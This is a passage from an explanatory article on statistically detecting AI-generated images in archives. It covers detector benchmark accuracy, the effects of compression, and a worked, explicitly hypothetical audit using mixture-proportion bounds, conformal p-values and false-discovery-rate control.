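| DIRE | 99.9 | 60.2 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 70.7 |
| FatFormer | 100.0 | 92.7 | 75.9 | 55.8 | 88.9 |
| F-ConV | 98.8 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| 49 squares with MMD | 99.4 | 83.5 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 91.0 |

ResNet-50 has probably learned Stable Diffusion's fingerprint and labels everything without it as real. The newer detectors generalise better, but they do poorly on different generators. Of the researchers' five 2025 baselines, AIDE had the highest average accuracy on the nine ImageNet generators, at 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for the patch method. Another baseline, Effort, reached 99.3% on BigGAN but 75.7% on a version of ADM. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold for each detector on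 each test, which an archive can't do without already knowing which images are generated.

The patch method does much worse on newer generators. On LDMFakeDetect, which covers nine of them, its average AUROC was 77.8%, compared with 74.1% for the better of two rivals. All the detectors were again trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The patch method reached 89.9% on Würstchen and 80.1% on FLUX, but only 68.1% on Midjourney and 62.9% on Playground. One rival scored 38.7% on Playground, worse than guessing, so it tended to rank the fakes as more real than the real photographs. Gerber and colleagues' test has a similar weakness when the planted fakes come from the wrong generator, but its errors affect one verdict on a whole batch, while these detectors' errors affect every picture.

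Pictures from social media are also hard to classify. On WildRF, which has equal numbers of real and generated images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, the patch method's accuracy was 78.6%, ten points higher than that of the detector published with the benchmark.

### Compressed pictures and odd photographs

The researchers also degraded the ImageNet test pictures. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered the patch method's average AUROC from 95.7% to 91.4%. The strongest blur lowered it to 81.2%, and the strongest noise to 81.8%. F-ConV did worse at every level, falling to 88.4%, 72.7% and 71.8% respectively. The effect of compression varied by generator, with AUROC falling only from 99.9% to 97.9% for BigGAN but from 94.6% to 86.4% for Latent Diffusion.

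These figures probably understate the problem for an archive that uses a fixed threshold. The researchers degraded the real and generated test pictures equally and kept the reference pictures clean. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even if compression raises every score. But a threshold set on clean photographs would then flag many real photographs that had been compressed.

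The method's mistakes on real pictures suggest the same thing. The researchers scored all 50,000 real images in ImageNet's validation set, and the most "fake-looking" included a macaw against heavily compressed foliage, a soft-focus bear, a school bus on black-and-white film and an impressionist painting of a cat. All of them are unusual compared with clean colour photographs, which is what the score measures. A birder's distant shot, cropped hard and saved several times, could easily look just as unusual.

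A better-matched reference set might reduce these false alarms, though the researchers didn't test this. Results hardly changed when the set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures, so an archive could probably use a few thousand of its own trusted photographs with similar cropping and compression. The network would still have learned its features from clean pictures, so a matched set might correct the threshold without restoring the accuracy lost to compression.

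## An audit of 10,000 images: from an alarm to a list of suspects

After an alarm on a whole set, an archive still has to decide which images to act on. How well it can do this depends mostly on the fraction of fakes in the set. The audit below is a made-up example with round numbers, not an experiment.

The archive has 10,000 suspect images, 10,000 reference images and a score it trained on other data. It also chose in advance a cut-off that flags 90% of fakes and 1% of real images. Few detectors do that well on images from an unfamiliar generator.

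### One cut-off and three fake fractions

If 2% of the suspect images are fake, the set contains 200 fakes and 9,800 real images. The cut-off flags 180 of the fakes and, on average, 98 of the real images, so the precision of the list is 180/278, or 65%. The cut-off flags about 100 images in the reference set, 178 fewer than in the suspect set. This difference is about nine times its standard error of 19, so the archive can be practically certain that the two sets differ.

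The same cut-off gives very different lists when fakes are rarer:

| Fake fraction δ | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Precision | Gap between the sets, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% | 9.3 |
| 0.4% | 36 | 100 | 27% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 0.6 |

With 0.4% fakes, a one-sided 5% test on the flag rates raises an alarm about 75% of the time. The alarm is correct, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged images are real. If the archive wrote to the photographer of every flagged image, it would contact 100 honest photographers to find 36 fakes. With 0.1% fakes, the difference in flag rates is small compared with the sampling noise, and the test raises an alarm only about 15% of the time.

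Let c be the share of fakes that the cut-off catches and r the share of real images that it flags. Then

precision = δc / (δc + (1 − δ)r).

The precision in this formula doesn't depend on the number of images, but the gap in standard errors grows with the square root of that number. With a million images on each side and 0.1% fakes, the gap would be over six standard errors and the precision would still be 8%. More data would make the archive more certain that the set contains fakes, but it wouldn't improve the list of suspects.

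A stricter cut-off improves precision. To reach 90% precision at δ = 0.4%, the cut-off would have to flag only 0.04% of real images while still catching 90% of the fakes, which is 25 times stricter than the one here.

Precision figures from balanced benchmarks hide this problem. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built a screen for chest X-rays submitted to medical datasets. They trained a simple classifier, which uses features from a pretrained network, on 1,500 genuine images and 1,500 from one generator. The screen flagged 110 of 2,297 new genuine X-rays (4.8%), all 1,000 images from that generator, and 4,677 of 5,000 (93.5%) from a generator it had not seen. In that test, 98% of the flagged images were fake, largely because most of the test images were. At the same rates, a collection of 10,000 images with 2% fakes from the unseen generator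 would give a list of 187 fakes and about 470 genuine X-rays, a precision of 28%.

### A floor under the fake fraction

The archive doesn't know δ or c, but it can observe the flag rates in both sets. Call the flag rate in the suspect set u. Then

u = δc + (1 − δ)r.

The cut-off can't catch more than all the fakes, so c is at most 1, and u is at most δ + (1 − δ)r. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (u − r) / (1 − r).

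*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) proves this inequality for any classifier. With 2% fakes, u is 2.78% and r is 1%, so the floor is 1.78/99, or 1.8%. The floor is below the true 2% only because the cut-off misses a tenth of the fakes.

The floor is easier to understand from the images that the cut-off doesn't flag. There are about 9,900 of them in the reference set and 9,722 in the suspect set, which is 1.8% fewer. Other images have replaced some of the ordinary ones, and they make up at least 1.8% of the suspect set.

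The archive should lower the floor to allow for sampling noise before relying on it. The gap of 1.78 percentage points has a standard error of 0.19, so a 95% lower confidence bound is about 1.5%, or 150 fakes. If 0.4% of the images are fake, the bound is typically about 0.1%, and if 0.1% are fake, it is usually zero. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a lower bound above zero is itself a two-sample test, since δ can't be positive if the sets have the same distribution.

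The bound from Blanchard and colleagues lets the tester search a whole family of classifiers for the highest floor, but its error margin has to cover every classifier at once. Even for a search over cut-offs on one fixed score, a standard inequality requires a margin of about 1.4 percentage points on each flag rate, or about 2.8 points in total. The gap between the two rates can't exceed 2 points when δ is 2%, so the floor drops to zero. They concede that such bounds tend to be too loose in practice, and an archive does better to fix one cut-off on separate data.

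With 10,000 images a side, the slightly biased estimate from the cut-off is far more useful than one based on a kind of image that the generator never makes, even though the floor is exact for such a kind. If the kind makes up 20% of real photographs, the reference set has about 2,000 of them and the suspect set about 1,960, and the ratio gives δ = 2% with no shortfall. But the standard error of that estimate is 2.8 percentage points, against 0.2 for the cut-off.

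Differences between the sets that have nothing to do with fakes also raise the floor. Shahriyar and colleagues ran their screen, with its threshold unchanged, on 957 genuine X-rays from another hospital collection, and it flagged 568 of them. With those rates, the formula gives a floor of 57% for a collection with no fakes.

### Why there is no ceiling

The inequality gives a minimum for δ, and one might hope that more data would turn it into an estimate. In general it doesn't. Suppose the truth is 98% real images and 2% from a generator g. Now imagine a second generator, half of whose output looks exactly like real photographs and half like the output of g. A set with 4% of its images from the second generator has the distribution

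0.96p + 0.04 × (½p + ½g) = 0.98p + 0.02g,

which is the same as before. No test can separate the two cases, even with unlimited images. Taken to the extreme, a generator that reproduced q exactly could have made the whole suspect set.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest fraction that explains the difference between p and q. That fraction equals δ only if g is not itself a mixture that includes some share of p. If the generator makes every kind of picture at least half as often as photographers do, half of its output is indistinguishable from real photographs, and the smallest fraction is at most δ/2. They also prove that no useful upper confidence bound on δ exists without further assumptions, apart from special cases such as a finite list of possible images. An audit can therefore support a claim of at least 150 fakes, but not a claim of at most 250.

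We can estimate the fraction of fakes if we assume that real photographers take some pictures the generator never makes. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) builds an estimator on conditions of this kind. We can test a guess d for the fraction by subtracting (1 − d)p from q and dividing by d. If d is at least δ, the result is a proper distribution of fakes and perhaps some real images. If d is too small, the subtraction removes more real images than the set contains. For example, a kind of picture that makes up 10% of real images and none of the fakes has a share of 9.8% in q. With a guess of 1%, the subtraction leaves 9.8% − 9.9% = −0.1%. A share can't be negative, so the guess must be too low.

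Ramaswamy and colleagues do the subtraction on the points that represent the distributions in kernel space, and measure how far the remainder lies from the nearest proper distribution. Their estimate is the guess at which that distance starts to rise. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under their strongest condition. However, one of their guarantees starts at a sample size that grows like 1/δ². At δ = 2%, that size is about 1.6 million images in each set for 95% confidence, even if the kernel separates real from fake by a full unit. That many images is sufficient, but the estimator may work with far fewer.

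The condition is doubtful for the bird archives. Any photograph might have gone through a retouching tool, and a light touch-up leaves a picture very close to its original, so every kind of bird photograph may include some with AI edits.

Labelled fakes from the right generator solve the problem differently, by measuring c. The archive can then solve for δ exactly:

δ = (u − r) / (c − r).

With c = 90%, this gives 1.78/89, or 2.0%. This estimate depends on c being right. If the planted fakes came from a generator whose images the cut-off catches only 60% of the time, the same flag rates would mean a fake fraction of 3.0%.

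### Scoring every image with a model that never saw it

So far, the score came from training on other data. An archive without such data has to train on the suspect set itself. It can train on one half, score the other and then swap the halves, as with the 500 digits, but each classifier then learns from only half of the fakes.

Rotating folds, also known as cross-fitting, score every image and leave more of the set for training:

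1. Divide both sets at random into five folds, each with 2,000 suspect and 2,000 reference images.
2. Train a classifier on four of the folds to tell suspect from reference images.
3. Use it to score the 4,000 images in the remaining fold.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds held out in turn.

Each classifier now trains on 8,000 suspect images instead of 5,000. With 2% fakes, that is 160 fakes instead of 100, which probably matters a good deal for labels this weak. Each burst of nearly identical frames must stay in one fold, or the classifier will score images after training on near-copies of them.

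More folds give each classifier more training images but take more computing time. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) also gives a statistical reason to limit the number of folds. With fewer folds, the fitted models are less alike, which may make their combined result less variable.

As with two halves, it is unsafe to merge the raw scores of different classifiers, so it is better to replace each suspect image's score with its rank among the 2,000 reference images in the same fold. Each fold can have its own exact permutation test because its classifier is fixed before the test. The archive can run each of the five tests at the 1% level and raise an alarm if any of them rejects. With the constructed cut-off and 2% fakes, the gap in each fold is still about four standard errors. With 0.4% fakes it is only one, so combining the folds this way loses most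 of the power.

### A p-value for a single image

The rank within the reference set leads to a p-value for each image. Take n real images that played no part in training (the calibration set), and let s be the score. For a suspect image x,

p-value(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

If x is a real photograph from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, so the probability of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This is the same argument as for shuffled labels, applied to one image at a time. Statisticians call these p-values conformal, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies them. The p-values are valid for any score, although a crude score gives few small ones.

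A p-value of 0.001 means that one real photograph in a thousand looks at least as suspicious as the image being tested, so among 10,000 real photographs about ten will have p-values that small. It doesn't mean that the image has a 0.1% chance of being real.

The calibration images also have to resemble the suspect set's real images in every respect unrelated to whether an image is generated, such as compression. Shahriyar and colleagues calibrated their screen this way on 3,000 genuine X-rays. After they compressed the test images as JPEGs at quality 75, the screen flagged 82% of the genuine ones at its nominal 5% level. Compressing the calibration images in the same way reduced that to 6.5%. It also reduced the share of fakes caught from the unfamiliar generator from 98.7% to 48.6%, because much of the earlier success had come from flagging nearly everything.

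All the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few odd-looking photographs, every suspect image's p-value comes out a little too small. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration images, the correlation between the p-values of any two real images is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect adds up over thousands of images. Fisher's method, for example, tests a whole set by adding the logarithms of its p-values, and it assumes they are independent. With 10,000 suspect and 10,000 calibration images, their formula puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at about 12%. With three times as many suspect as calibration images, the rate is 20.5%. A permutation test on the two sets of scores avoids this error.

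### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Flagging every image with a p-value below 1% gives the list from the start of the audit, which has about 100 real images whatever the number of fakes. An archive would usually prefer to limit the share of real images on the list. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate, and it counts as zero when the list is empty. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule for controlling it in 1995. With m suspect images and a target rate α:

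1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with αk/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no larger than αk/m.
4. Flag the k images with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

To see why this works, suppose the archive flags every image with a p-value of at most z. The list will include at most about mz real images by chance. If it has k entries, the share of real images is at most about mz/k, which is no more than α when z is at most αk/m. The rule picks the longest list that meets this condition.

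Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee was for independent p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that it survives the dependence created by a shared calibration set, because that dependence is positive: an unlucky calibration set pushes all the p-values the same way. The false discovery rate is then at most (1 − δ)α. (For a suspect set with many fakes, the rule is stricter than necessary. A correction by the statistician John Storey estimates 1 − δ from the number of large p-values and relaxes the target to match, and Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the guarantee too.)

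#### Ten images or none

With 10,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. With m = 10,000 and α = 10%, the rule compares the kth smallest p-value with k/100,000, which reaches 1/10,001 only when k is at least 10. So the rule flags either no images or at least ten. A list of ten qualifies only if all ten outscore every calibration image. A longer list can include less extreme images. For example, twenty qualify even if one calibration image outscores them all. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calls this the rank-feasibility constraint. Its example has 1,000 images on each side, a 10% target and five anomalies in the suspect set. Even a perfect score has a power of only 3.1% there, because at least five ordinary images would also have to get very small p-values by luck. With ten anomalies, its power is 100%.

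The minimum length of the list is about m/(αn), so a larger reference set lowers it:

| Reference images for calibration | Fewest images the rule can flag, if it flags any |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives a matching rule of thumb. About m/(αk) reference images are enough to do nearly as well as a tester who knows the exact distribution of real scores and can detect k fakes. For 100 detectable fakes among 10,000 images, that is 1,000 reference images.

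Besides meeting the minimum, the score must separate fakes from real images very far out in the tail. Even when δ is 2%, 35% of the images flagged at the 1% cut-off are real, far above the 10% target. Suppose a stricter cut-off flags 0.13% of real images and still catches 60% of the fakes. The list then has 120 fakes and about 13 real images, which just meets the target.

If 0.4% of the 10,000 images are fake, there are 40 to find. Suppose 12 of them score higher than every reference image and the other 28 look like ordinary photographs. About one real image will also score that high, so the archive gets a list of about 13 suspects. If only 8 fakes score that high, the list is usually empty. The two-sample test may well have raised an alarm on the same set, and an alarm with an empty list is still a legitimate result.

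Published detector scores don't help much to predict which of these will happen. AUROC, the usual summary, averages over every false-flag rate from 0 to 100%, while the rule here works at rates of about 0.1%. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, scores with the same AUROC differed in power by tens of percentage points.

#### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an archive has only one. With 10,000 calibration images and a p-value cut-off of 1%, the true false-flag rate varies by about a tenth of its value from one calibration set to another. With the cut-off at the smallest possible p-value, the rate depends only on the highest-scoring calibration image. By the formula of Bates and colleagues, about one archive in seven would then have a false-flag rate at least twice the nominal one.

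They offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment raises the smallest p-value from about 1/10,000 to 4.6/10,000, which in the audit lengthens the shortest possible nonempty list from ten images to 47. An archive that plans to delete images or ban contributors may find the adjustment worthwhile, but with 40 fakes in the set the list would almost always be empty.

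#### The rule and rotating folds

Rotating folds complicate the guarantee. Each fold has only 2,000 reference images for calibration, so the smallest p-value is 1/2,001. If the archive applies the rule to all 10,000 suspect images at once, the shortest list is 50 images. If it applies the rule within each fold, the minimum stays at ten and the guarantee stays exact for that fold's list. But if 0.4% of the images are fake, each fold has only about eight fakes, fewer than the minimum list length.

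The archive could instead compare each suspect image with all 10,000 held-out reference scores from the five folds. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, warn that p-values of this type generally lack the positive dependence the proof relies on, so the rule may still work but is not guaranteed to.

Their own method, AdaDetect, trains on the suspect images and keeps the guarantee. It splits the reference set in two and mixes the second part into the suspect set. A classifier then learns to separate the first part from this mixture, without labels showing which images in the mixture are suspect. It may well memorise the mixture, but it does so equally for the suspect images and the reference images in it. A real suspect image is therefore as likely as a reference image in the mixture to get any given rank, so those reference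 images can serve as the calibration set.

Hiding reference images among the suspect ones dilutes the fakes. If the archive hides 5,000, the fakes fall from 2% of the suspect set to 1.3% of the combined pile. The ideal ranking stays the same, but the classifier has a weaker signal to learn from. Calibrating with 5,000 images also lengthens the shortest possible list to 20. When there are many more reference images than suspect ones, Marandon and colleagues recommend hiding as many reference images as there are suspect ones. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) also trains on both sets, but replaces p-values with e-values, non-negative scores that average at most 1 for a real image.

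### The chance that one image is fake

The p-value compares an image with real photographs only. The chance that a suspect image is fake also depends on how common such images are in the suspect set. In terms of q/p instead of the logit, the formula from the digit experiment is

1 − (1 − δ)p/q.

Marandon and colleagues prove that ranking by this quantity finds the most fakes for a given share of real images on the list. The two sets are enough to estimate q/p, but the fraction δ has to come from elsewhere, and the answer depends on it more for some images than for others:

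| q/p | Chance of being fake, δ = 2% | δ = 4% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 36% | 53% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 93% |

The three columns fit the same two sets equally well, because the data can't rule out a generator that also makes ordinary-looking pictures. An image ten times as common in the suspect set as in the reference set is probably fake in every column. For an image with a ratio near 1, the chance of being fake is roughly whatever δ was assumed.

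The chance rises with δ, so the archive can use the lower bound on δ to get a minimum for every image, provided its estimate of q/p is accurate. The formula also works for groups of images. The flagged images make up 2.78% of the suspect set and 1% of the reference set, so their ratio is 2.78. The formula then gives 1 − 0.98/2.78, or 65%, which matches the precision in the first table. Even with δ set to zero, it gives 64%. An archive can therefore put a minimum on the precision of its list without any labelled fakes. Blanchard and colleagues derive a bound on the false discovery rate in the same way.

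Some targets are out of reach for any method. Suppose no kind of picture is more than ten times as common in the generator's output as among real photographs, and δ is 0.4%. Then q/p is at most 1.036, and even the most suspicious image in the set has at most a 4% chance of being fake. No cut-off can produce a list that is 90% fake, or even 10%, although a large enough sample would leave no doubt that the set contains fakes.
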